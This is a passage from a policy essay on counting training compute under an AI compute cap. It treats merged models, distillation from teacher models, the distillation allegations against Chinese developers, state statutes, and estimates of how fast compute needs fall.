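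Companies already have much of the evidence that could settle this. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much compute they use for experiments in each area over time, and how much they use to run AI systems for research, for which there is no public data. For a cap, companies would need to report operations as well as dollars, and to report failed runs, searches and synthetic data separately. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes another useful figure, the yearly fall in the FLOP needed to reach a fixed score on a test. If that fall slowed at companies that kept hiring but whose research compute had stopped growing, it would be good evidence that experiments are the bottleneck.

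Researchers could also run a direct test by giving similar teams the same training problem and different compute budgets. The teams would have to check their best ideas on a much larger model at the end, because the dispute is about whether discoveries made with little compute still work at scale.

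## Whether models combined from several runs count as one

The case for adding up compute is much stronger for merged models than for deleted trial models, because the parameters of every merged model go into the finished product and those of deleted trial models do not. A cap still needs rules for when several runs have produced a single model and how to add up their compute if they share part of their history.

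### How separate runs end up in one model

Most models already come from several runs in sequence, and the later stages can improve them a lot. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, trained a small model in mathematics and then applied reinforcement learning, which raised its average score on two maths tests from 41.9 to 55.8. Later training can also erase earlier skills. A regulator couldn't measure how much of each stage's effect remains in the final model, so a cumulative count adds the operations of every stage.

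A developer can also train several models of the same design side by side and merge them by weight averaging, which means averaging them parameter by parameter. If a parameter is 0.2 in one model and 0.4 in another, it becomes 0.3 in the merged model. Averaging six models of 111 billion parameters each takes only about 10^12 operations, a ten-billionth of the reporting threshold in MIRI's agreement.

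Averaging works only if the models are still similar. Developers therefore usually make several copies of one model, train each copy on different data and average the results. These separately trained copies are called branches.

A third method keeps part of each branch intact. Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The developer places the feed-forward parts of all the branches side by side as "experts" and adds a router, a small component that chooses which experts process each token. The experts share the remaining parameters, which the developer either averages across the branches or left unchanged while training them. The result is a mixture of experts, a design that many developers also train in a single run.

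A system can use several complete models without combining their parameters. It might average their predictions for the next word, or send each question to whichever model seems most suitable.

### What merging has achieved

In *Model soups* (2022), Wortsman and colleagues averaged the parameters of separately trained models, and the resulting model performed better than the individual ones. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues note in *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) that the original models differed only in their hyperparameters. According to *MixtureKit* (2025), the main attraction of merging is that the merged model keeps many of the strengths of a group of models but takes no more compute to run than one of them.

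To combine different kinds of knowledge, Li, Gururangan and colleagues (2022), in *Branch-Train-Merge*, trained branches on separate domains, such as scientific and legal text, and combined the branches' predictions when the system was in use. With the same training compute, the system predicted text better than an ordinary language model. It did not do well when they split the data at random, so the gain depended on specialisation. A later version sorted the data into domains automatically. According to *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024), its small experts performed about as well as ordinary models of equivalent size with far fewer operations.

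Branch-Train-Merge doesn't produce a single model, so the whole can't be fine-tuned further. Sukhbaatar and colleagues fixed this with a router. They trained three copies of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, one each on mathematics, code and Wikipedia. They then joined these copies and the original as four experts, and trained the joined model on another 80 billion tokens. It scored 47.9 on average across their tests, compared with 40.7 for the original model and 43.4 for the same four models combined with Branch-Train-Merge.

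By 2025, developers were using merging to build commercial models. Cohere's technical report *Command A* (2025) describes two rounds of merging in building a model with 111 billion parameters. The company fine-tuned six copies of one model for different abilities, including code, safety and mathematics, and averaged them. It then trained six more specialists from the average, mostly with reinforcement learning methods, and averaged those too. More complicated ways of merging brought no significant improvement. Cohere valued the method partly because separate teams could work at the same time. The report's headline results compare Command A with other companies' models, so they don't show whether one continuous run would have done as well.

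Adding more specialists doesn't always help much. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) gives scores for mixtures of five specialised versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Adding a third specialist to one pair changed its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 0.1 percentage points. None of its ten test scores moved by more than about four points, and some fell. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise finds "both promise and limitations" in research on scale.

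### Whether merged models match a single run

The best test for a cap is to give two teams the same starting model and the same number of operations, then have one team train branches and the other a single model. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) came closest to this in *FlexOlmo*. They started from a model with 7 billion parameters and trained branches on mathematics, educational text and code. The original and its branches, joined by a router, scored 47.8, compared with 46.3 for a mixture of experts trained in one run with the same number of operations.

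The table sets this beside the other comparisons. Each row uses different tests, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

| Study | Combined model | Single run | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | 47.9 | 47.3 | Combined model took 8% less chip time but about 40% more FLOP |
| Shi and colleagues, four experts | 47.8 | 46.3 | Equal training FLOP |
| Shi and colleagues, three experts | 52.8 | 49.8 | Equal training FLOP, but the combined model takes 2.5 times as much to run |
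| Morrison and colleagues, five experts | 49.1 | 50.5 | Matched by training stages |

In the first row, Sukhbaatar and colleagues matched the models on chip time. Separate branches use chips more efficiently because they don't have to keep exchanging data, so the combined model processed 533 billion tokens in slightly less chip time than the single run took to process 252 billion. We can convert these token counts to operations with C = 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters active for each token. That was 6.7 billion while the branches trained and 11.1 billion for a mixture of experts. Beyond the ancestor, the combined model took about 2.35 × 10^22 FLOP and the single run about 1.68 × 10^22. Merging therefore used 40% more operations, which are what a cap counts, for a gain of 0.6 points.

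In Shi and colleagues' four-expert test, doubling the compute and data of the single run raised its score to 51.5. Merging scored somewhat higher than a single run with the same compute, but gained far less than doubling did. Merging's 1.5-point lead may be partly noise, since they used only 100 questions per subtask.

Plain averaging did much worse on branches that had diverged. In Shi and colleagues' four-expert test, the average scored 39.6, while the mathematics branch alone scored 42.5. Morrison and colleagues' average scored 36.9 when the models had only been through post-training, but 6.5 when they had also had a long stage of further pre-training on their own subjects. Cohere had more success, probably because its specialists all started from the same fine-tuned model and were also trained on some of one another's kinds of data.

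So joined experts seem to do about as well as a single run with the same compute, at least when most of the training happened before the branches split. Sukhbaatar and colleagues' branches together processed less than a quarter as many tokens as their ancestor, and the branches in Shi and colleagues' comparisons processed an even smaller share. These comparisons don't cover cases where the branches receive most of the compute. Branches tend to drift further apart the longer they train separately, so merging might work less well in those cases.

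### Counting a shared ancestor once

Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, makes eight copies, trains each copy with another 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then combines the eight into one model. The amount of compute that counts toward the cap depends on how the rule treats combined models.

| What the rule counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| The largest single run | 5 × 10^23 |
| The ancestor and one branch | 7 × 10^23 |
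| The ancestor once and all eight branches | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| The ancestor again for every branch | 5.6 × 10^24 |

No run exceeds 10^24 FLOP, so the model would be legal under a cap that applied the same limit to each run separately. Under MIRI's agreement, however, each branch would exceed the lower limit on post-training. Both rules that add up the branches' compute put the model over the cap, but their totals differ by 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP because the second rule counts the shared ancestor seven extra times.

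The European Commission doesn't settle which of these two totals is right, but counting the ancestor once is the consistent rule. If the developer had trained the ancestor on the same eight portions of data one after another, the model would have taken (2 × 10^23) + 8 × (5 × 10^23) = 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the branches in parallel takes the same number of operations, so the total should be the same.

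Counting the ancestor once for every branch also gives absurd results when the branches do no training. If a developer copies the ancestor eight times and averages the copies, the result is identical to the ancestor. The rule would still count eight times the ancestor's compute, or 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and put a legal model over the cap.

Adding up the full compute totals of merged models counts their shared pre-training more than once, and repeated merging makes this error grow. Command A's developers merged six branches, trained six more from the result and merged those. Adding up the full totals at each merge would have counted the original pre-training 36 times.

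A law could avoid this in the way a compute graph does, by counting each run behind the merged model just once. For two models A and B,

C(merged) = C(A) + C(B) − C(shared)

where C(shared) is the compute of the runs they have in common. The order of the merges then makes no difference. If a developer averages checkpoints saved at different points in one run, the total is just the compute of that run.

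The rule should also count unmerged branches separately. The Commission treats a provider's later work on its own model as part of the same model, partly because merging makes it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. Read literally, this makes eight branches a single model even if the company never merges them. That may be convenient for paperwork, but a cap would then ban eight products of 7 × 10^23 FLOP each because they started from the same model.

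Choosing how to merge models also takes compute. Cohere chose the weight of each specialist partly by brute-force search, and found that testing the candidate mixtures took much more compute than the merging. The Commission exempts tests that only diagnose a model, but these tests helped to set the merged model's parameters. Under MIRI's definition, which includes any search that optimises parameters, the whole process might be a training run. A cap would need an explicit rule to count the tests, which would be consistent with counting the rejected samples of synthetic data.

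### Systems that use several models

Branch-Train-Merge shows why a rule about parameters isn't quite enough. It stores its experts as separate models, but several of them may contribute to the prediction of each word. The experts' independence can even be useful. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares ensembles, which are separately trained models that make predictions together, with alternatives and reports none that beat the ensemble. When the researchers trained ten models jointly instead, the group barely outperformed a single model, so the separate runs were part of what made the ensemble work.

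Miotti's limit on AI "systems" could apply to all the models in an ensemble together, but the Commission's count does not include a separate total for the ensemble.

Counting every model that a system uses would be too broad. Suppose a small company writes a travel-booking program that sends some questions to one commercial model and some to another, each trained with 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The program would count as 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP and be illegal under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, although the company had trained no models.

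Such a program may not gain much from having two models, either. Shi and colleagues tried two versions of a system in which a language model sends each question to one specialist. The versions scored 40.0 and 40.8, less than the mathematics specialist alone. A system that picks one model per question can't answer better than its best model for that question.

A workable rule would count models together if a developer supplies them as a fixed group that computes each word jointly, and separately if they only exchange finished answers. This would cover ensembles and leave out the travel program. It would also leave out a team of AI agents that divide up a long project, even though such a team might be more capable than an ensemble. But the team's ability depends heavily on how the agents work together and how long they run, which training compute doesn't measure, so it would be better to regulate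 such teams through tests of the whole system.

### Branches from different organisations

Shi and colleagues designed their method for organisations, such as hospitals and banks, that can't share their data. Each one downloads the same public model, trains an expert on its own records and contributes only the expert. The combined model can be used without further training, which raised its score by only 1.1 points from 46.7.

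If eight hospitals did this with the numbers in the example, each would hold a legal model of 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Somebody could then create the model of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP by joining the experts, with hardly any computation. A rule based on how much compute a company used itself, like the Commission's one-third rule, would attribute almost no compute to whoever joined them.

The fairest approach is to make whoever combines the models responsible for the total compute, because a hospital that publishes an expert can't know what strangers will combine it with. That person needs to know how each expert was made, so the law would have to require anyone who shares a trained model above some size to disclose how much compute went into it and which model it was built from. Members of a joint project could agree on a total before they began and divide it among themselves.

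Open models often come without such records, and a single merge can involve many training runs. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) reports merging up to 12 publicly available fine-tuned versions of each of four open models. The base model was known in every case, but a regulator would still need an estimate of the compute used to fine-tune each version.

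Counting the compute is harder if the ancestor is unknown. Suppose two downloaded models took 6 × 10^23 FLOP each. If they share no training, the merged model took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. If 5 × 10^23 of each total belongs to the same ancestor, it took only 7 × 10^23. A regulator could assume that the histories are separate unless the developer shows otherwise. Shared ancestry lowers the total, so the developer would have a good reason to find evidence of it. Comparing the parameters would often help, because models that have only had light fine-tuning should still closely resemble their ancestor.

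### Components that add little

A developer might object that one branch contributed almost nothing, so counting all the compute behind it would be excessive. Shi and colleagues found that removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks. Some of their experts were also much worse than the original model when used alone.

A component's weight in an average isn't a reliable measure of what it adds. Cohere found that raising a specialist's weight usually improved performance in its own subject, but the effect on other subjects was much harder to predict. A rule that counted 10% of a branch's compute because the branch had a weight of 10% would therefore only appear precise.

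A simpler rule is to count every component in full and let the developer leave one out. Removing a component that adds little would do the developer little harm. Removal is easy in Shi and colleagues' design, where an expert and its part of the router can be taken out without retraining. Morrison and colleagues could replace their code expert and retrain only the router. The old expert's runs would then no longer be part of the new model's history, provided that none of its parameters remained in the shared layers.

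A developer can't just remove a model from a merge once later training has built on it. Command A's second set of specialists inherited parameters from all six specialists in the first set. To remove one of those six, the developer would have to go back to the first merge and repeat everything after it.

### Full addition or a discount

Full addition treats an operation in a branch as equal to one in a continuous run. A discounted sum would count the ancestor and the largest branch in full, and only a fraction d of the compute in the other branches:

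C = ancestor + largest branch + d × (other branches)

With d = 1, all the compute is counted in full, and the example comes to 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. With d = 0.5, it comes to 2.45 × 10^24 FLOP, still well over a cap of 10^24. The model would fit under that cap only if d were below about 0.09. The choice of d matters more for models with two or three branches.

The argument for counting less than the full sum is strongest when the combined runs are near-duplicates. Cohere describes averaging several runs that differ only in their random seeds (numbers that set things like the order of the data), which can make the result more robust. Five such runs of 3 × 10^23 FLOP each would count as 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP if their compute were added in full, but the averaged model would probably be less capable than a single model trained with that much compute.

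But no single value of d fits the evidence. In Shi and colleagues' four-expert test, a single run at equal compute improved on the original model by 9.4 points, joined experts by 10.9 and plain averaging by 2.7. On these figures, joined experts would get no discount, while averaged experts might get a large one. A law could set a value for each method, but the values would need revising as methods improved.

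A poor score straight after a merge can also be misleading, because further training may improve the model. Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained their joined model further because its parts had never learned to work together, and Cohere used a final "polishing" stage partly to repair flaws that merging had introduced. A discount based on the first score could be much too large for the model that people eventually used.

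Adding up the full compute of every run is the better default for a cap because an inspector can calculate the total from the records before anyone merges the models, while setting a discount requires predicting how well the merge will work. The main drawback is that this rule will sometimes forbid a merged model that is weaker than a legal one from a single run. A regulator could reduce this problem by exempting repeated runs of the same design if the developer first showed on smaller models that averaging brought only a small gain.

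Better experiments could justify a more general discount. Researchers would need to start from a small ancestor, put most of the compute into the branches, and compare the combined model with single runs of several sizes. If combining eight branches consistently matched a single run with half their total compute, it would be reasonable to count about half of that total for that method.

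## Whether learning from another model's outputs should count

A merged model inherits parameters from its components, so a regulator can trace where they came from. A model can also acquire another model's abilities by training on that model's outputs. This transfers none of the original model's parameters, and the extra training may take less than a thousandth of the compute that produced the original.

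### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation usually starts with a list of prompts, such as mathematics problems. The developer has the teacher answer each one, often several times, and throws away wrong or badly written answers. The student then trains on the remaining answers as it would on any other text. It predicts each token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the teacher's token more likely. In another version, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. These contain more information than the chosen token alone, but the developer needs closer access to the teacher to get them.

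The student can have a different size and design from the teacher, because only text or probabilities pass between them. It picks up abilities because a good answer contains the method as well as the result. A worked solution shows which step came first, where the teacher checked its work and which approaches it abandoned. The teacher may have learned this method through reinforcement learning, which took a huge number of attempts and gave little feedback on each beyond whether the final answer was right. In contrast, the student gets a correction on every token of a solution that works.

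Synthetic data also includes exercises that one model writes, or web pages it rewrites, for another model to train on. This uses the first model's compute to improve the second, even if the second never imitates the first.

### Three costs in DeepSeek-R1's students

Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, generate its outputs and train the student. The students of DeepSeek-R1 are a good example because DeepSeek published most of the necessary numbers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes six students, built on open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each trained on the same 804,745 samples, which averaged 5,355 tokens and totaled about 4.3 billion.

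Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, compared with six for training, because the model only runs forward. The teacher has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The table gives the compute figures for the student with 32 billion parameters.

| Cost | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the teacher | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
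| Generating the samples | 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion | 3.2 × 10^20 |
| Training the student, one pass | 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion | 8.3 × 10^20 |
| Training the student, three passes | 3 × 8.3 × 10^20 | 2.5 × 10^21 |

The table's figures are calculated as if the teacher wrote every sample and the developer discarded none. But some samples came from older DeepSeek data, and the developer kept only correct answers to the reasoning problems and did not report how many it rejected. The students made two or three passes through the data.

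Counting the rejected answers could raise the figure in the table a lot. Creating the data took 5,000 hours on H800 chips. If these are as fast as H100s and ran at 50% utilisation, they performed about 8.9 × 10^21 FLOP, nearly 30 times the table's figure. The true number is probably between the two, since chips generating text tend to run well below 50% utilisation.

Generating the samples and training the student therefore took between 2.8 × 10^21 and 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that the finished teacher took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 350 to 1,400 times as much.

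Under MIRI's agreement, the student's training run would be a quarter of the size at which a report is required. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster allowed without registration, would finish it in less than four days at 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation.

A cumulative count also includes the compute used to train the model each student started from. The next table assumes that each starting model processed 18 trillion tokens, and it uses the lower figure for generating samples. AIME 2024 is an American mathematics competition for high-school students.

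| Student's parameters | AIME 2024 score | Total without the teacher | Total with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 1.6 × 10^23 | 4.2 × 10^24 |
| 7 billion | 55.5% | 7.6 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| 32 billion | 72.6% | 3.5 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |

Counting the teacher multiplies the smallest student's total compute by about 26 but roughly doubles the largest one's. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, counting the teacher would put the two smaller students over the limit, while the largest would exceed it either way.

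### What students gain from a teacher

Guo and colleagues also tested what a student model could achieve without a teacher. They trained the same 32-billion-parameter starting model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems.

| Test | Reinforcement learning, no teacher | Distilled student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
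| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation closed between 43% and 78% of the gap to the teacher, and it probably took less compute than reinforcement learning. Each step of reinforcement learning involved 512 attempts, so 10,000 steps involved about 5.1 million. If an attempt averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, generating the attempts and training on them took 8 × (32 × 10^9) × (2.56 × 10^10), or about 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is more than twice the lower estimate for distillation.

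This is a single comparison by the company that made the models. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) still attributes the finding to the project itself and cites no independent replication, so the gain for newer models is uncertain.

The "no teacher" model may also have had some indirect help, because its pre-training data could have included other models' reasoning. Guo and colleagues therefore ran a further test on a 7-billion-parameter model released before OpenAI's first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. Small models can evidently learn to reason without a teacher, but this one came nowhere near the distilled 7-billion-parameter student's 55.5%. (The two had different starting models, so the comparison is loose.)

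### What distillation doesn't pass on

Students mostly learn what the samples cover. About three-quarters of DeepSeek's samples were about mathematics or code. The smallest student scored 28.9% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but only 33.8% on graduate-level science, where GPT-4o scored 49.9%. Size still matters too, because the student also trailed GPT-4o at programming despite the code in its training.

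The starting model matters too. The 70-billion-parameter student built on Llama did slightly worse on AIME than the 32-billion-parameter student built on Qwen. No student matched the teacher on any of the four tests in the table. Guo and colleagues think further progress may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) examines the limits more generally, using cross-entropy, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Given enough compute, ordinary training always matches the best distillation, though larger students need more compute to reach that point. If the teacher's training compute is included, the best distilled student is always worse than a model trained in the ordinary way with the same total compute. Distillation may still save compute overall if one teacher trains several students, or if the developer needed the teacher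 for customers anyway.

These results are about predicting text, so they may not hold for reasoning learned from worked solutions. But like DeepSeek's evidence, they suggest that distillation is much better at spreading an existing ability with little compute than at creating a new one. A small student model can run almost anywhere, so distillation is a bigger worry for someone who wants a cap to keep dangerous abilities off ordinary computers than for someone who wants it only to stop the most capable model from getting more capable.

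### The case for leaving the teacher out

No developer can trace every model whose outputs are in its training data. Guo and colleagues write that they trained DeepSeek's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic data, but they found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If accidental exposure counted, DeepSeek would have to add to its own total the training compute of several OpenAI models that it had never used and whose size it didn't know.

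A teacher model can make a difference even if it supplied only a small share of the data, so a regulator couldn't safely ignore it on that basis. DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens are about 0.02% of the 18 trillion assumed for the starting model. A limit on the number of teacher-written tokens would work better than a percentage, although the right number would depend on how useful each token was.

Opponents also object that the teacher's compute would be counted again for every student. As with a shared ancestor, that isn't a problem in itself, because a cap applies to each model separately. A better objection is that a full count is a poor measure of what each student learned. DeepSeek's six students would each get the same extra 4 × 10^24 FLOP, although their AIME scores ranged from 28.9% to 72.6%.

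Dividing the teacher's compute among the students wouldn't help. Each of the six would get about 6.7 × 10^23 FLOP, but DeepSeek published the teacher, so anyone can train another. Each new student would shrink the share, so a developer couldn't know its own total in advance.

### The case for counting the teacher

The student's abilities depend on the teacher's training. When *Distillation Scaling Laws* counts the compute used to train the teacher, distilling a single student no longer has an advantage, which suggests that the student was benefiting from compute that somebody else had already used.

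Leaving teachers out of the count would also give developers a way around the rule on inherited parameters. If a developer continues training an old model that took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a cumulative count includes all of that compute. If the developer instead trains a new model from random values and then has it learn from the old model's answers, none of the old model's training counts. The new model still needs its own pre-training, which counts, but this approach could keep a developer near the cap from exceeding it.

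DeepSeek-R1 is an example of how this could happen inside one project, without any intention to evade a rule. Guo and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a model called R1-Zero. They used its filtered and rewritten answers to start training a second model, which they then trained with reinforcement learning too. They used the second model's answers to train a fresh copy of the original base model, which became R1 after more reinforcement learning.

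R1-Zero took 101,000 of the project's 147,000 reported chip-hours, but none of those hours adjusted R1's parameters. At 50% utilisation, they come to about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which a rule exempting all teachers would not count. That is small next to R1's pre-training compute, but the exemption would matter more for a company that used most of its compute on reinforcement learning.

MIRI's agreement would let people keep using models that existed before the cap, including to write training data. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the strongest teachers would therefore be older models that nobody could legally train again. If the compute used to train them didn't count toward a new model's total, developers could keep transferring their abilities to new models that formally complied with the cap.

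### When the developer doesn't know or won't say

A rule that counts teacher models depends on someone reporting them, and a developer that obtained a teacher's outputs by fraud would have good reason not to. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

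These claims come from Anthropic, a competitor that also supports limits on chip exports to China, and Fortune (2026) treats them as allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and other technical evidence, sometimes with help from industry partners, but its post doesn't include enough of this evidence for outsiders to check the claims.

If the account is right, MiniMax could have counted the exchanges, but it would have needed to know Claude's size to estimate the compute used to generate them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each exchange involved 5,000 tokens and Claude used 100 billion parameters for each token. Generating all 6.5 × 10^10 tokens would then have taken 2 × (100 × 10^9) × (6.5 × 10^10), or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Even ten times that amount would be only 13% of a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

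The teacher's training compute is a much bigger unknown. If training Claude took close to 10^27 FLOP, Sacks's figure for the leading models, counting it would put the student a thousand times over the cap. A regulator could tolerate a poor estimate of the generating compute, but if the teacher's training counted too, the student's legality would depend on whether anyone admitted to using Claude.

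The developers reportedly got access through resellers, some of which mixed this traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A buyer might not be sure which model had answered. The access also broke Anthropic's terms, so the developers would have had to admit the violation to report their compute honestly.

The company that runs the teacher model is better placed to report. Anthropic says it caught the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax released its new model. It also says that when it launched a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A law could require companies to keep records of large customers and report suspicious bulk use. Companies would miss some of this use and would have a commercial reason to accuse their rivals, so a regulator would need to examine the records itself.

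The disclosure also shows that a law covering only imitation, meaning training on a teacher's answers, would miss other ways of learning from a model. Anthropic says these developers collected answers to train on, but also generated tasks for reinforcement learning and had Claude grade answers.

### What the statutes say about distillation

New York briefly had a statute that explicitly covered distillation. The first version of the RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), applied to the largest and most expensive models, and to any model distilled from one of them if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

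A student therefore took on its teacher's legal status, and nobody had to add up their compute. This avoided arguments about how much of the teacher's training to count, but the definitions left large gaps:

- The $5 million covered only the final training run. At MIRI's rate of about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, that buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP, while the three training passes for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would cost about $2,500.
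- Distillation meant "supervised" training of a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A student of the same size as its teacher wouldn't qualify, and neither would one that used the teacher only as a grader in reinforcement learning.
- The duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, so a small company with one distilled model would have had none.

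The amended act of March 2026 repealed all of this, and its text, published by the New York State Senate, doesn't mention distillation. Fine-tuning a student on a teacher's answers would count toward the student's total, but nothing in the definition adds the teacher's own training. Gluck (2026) finds in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that California's definition has the same scope, apart from New York's geographic limit and its exemption for academic research.

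The European Commission also leaves out the teacher's training, though it does count the compute used to generate private data.

### Rules between full counting and none

New York's first approach suggests a compromise for a cap. A regulator could assign the student the higher of its own compute total and the teacher's, instead of adding the two together. The table compares this rule with the simpler ones under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The eight specialists in the last row share no training.

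| Case | Leave out teachers | Add teachers | Use the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher of 8 × 10^23 and a student of 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23, legal | 1.1 × 10^24, banned | 8 × 10^23, legal |
| An older teacher of 4 × 10^24 and a student of 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23, legal | 4.3 × 10^24, banned | 4 × 10^24, banned |
| Eight specialist teachers of 7 × 10^23 each and a student of 5 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^23, legal | 6.1 × 10^24, banned | 7 × 10^23, legal |

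In the first row, adding the teacher's compute would let a developer sell the large model but not a smaller version distilled from it, even though the smaller one would usually be less capable. Anthropic notes that leading developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Using the highest total instead of full addition would allow both to be sold and still block students of older models that are over the cap.

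It fails in the last row, where a developer uses distillation to combine eight models that it couldn't legally merge. A regulator could fix this by adding up the teachers' compute, counting any shared training once, and then comparing the sum with the student's own total. The eight specialists' compute would total 5.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the student would be illegal.

This rule could apply only to teacher models that a developer deliberately used, including graders and models that wrote tasks. Model-written text that a developer collected from the web by accident would stay exempt. A developer usually knows when it has asked a model for 800,000 answers, so honest companies could comply without tracing the origin of every web page.

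Enforcement would be weakest for teachers with public parameters. Their training compute is often easy to estimate, as it is for R1, but no company keeps a record of who uses them. Sixteen H100s can hold all of R1's parameters in 8-bit form, so somebody could generate the samples and train a student without having to register the cluster under MIRI's agreement.

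## How fast compute needs fall

Even a cap with perfect counting rules gets looser every year, because better methods and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of about 1.6 to 60. MIRI's agreement requires no approval below 10^22 FLOP. A capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today would reach that threshold in about ten years at the slowest rate and just over one year at the fastest.

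### Effective compute

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of capability. If the least compute used to reach a certain test score fell from 9 × 10^23 FLOP last year to 3 × 10^23 this year, efficiency has tripled. The term covers better training data as well as better algorithms.

Researchers also express the gain as extra compute:

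Effective compute = physical compute × efficiency gain

If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^24 FLOP the year before, so its effective compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year: 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms. Under a cap, better hardware and higher spending can't take a run past the limit, but better algorithms can still raise its effective compute.

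Nobody has trained a model with 2015 methods and 2025 amounts of compute, so most estimates rely on models that developers happened to release. The simplest approach is to pick a test score, find the least training compute any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. The alternative is to fit a formula that links compute, date and performance, using all the models at once. Both approaches have limited data because many companies don't publish their training compute.

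### Three estimates from released models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In simplified form it is:

Error = A / P^α + B / D^β

The error measures how badly a model predicts text, P is the model's parameter count, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The formula represents progress by multiplying P and D by factors that grow at a constant rate each year, as if newer developers had extra parameters and data. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given error halves about every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The study covers only pre-training.

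Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, wanted to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on a single scale of capability, and then related that scale to compute:

Capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much adding compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimates of k come from comparing models of different sizes within three of Meta's Llama families, since each family used one recipe throughout. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models that weren't distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year, so compute needs fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

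That result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and Llama 3.1 gives 20.

The fastest estimate is in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, who is also lead author on MIRI's draft agreement. Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks. For each level, he drew a line through the models that used the least training compute. The median line fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most came to 57, which the title rounds to 60.

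| Estimate | Measure of capability | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Error in predicting text | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score from 38 benchmarks | 6× | 1× to 50× across the Llama families |
| Scher, 2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× (80%, around his own guess of 20×) |

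Comparisons of individual models give some support to the faster rates. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out seven and a half months after the first, took about a tenth of the compute and scored higher. At that pace, compute needs would fall by a factor of about 40 in a year. But this is a single pair from one company, and such a pair is easy to pick with hindsight. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took the same training compute and did much worse on a test of general knowledge. That comparison suggests that compute needs fall by a factor of only 2 to 5 a year.

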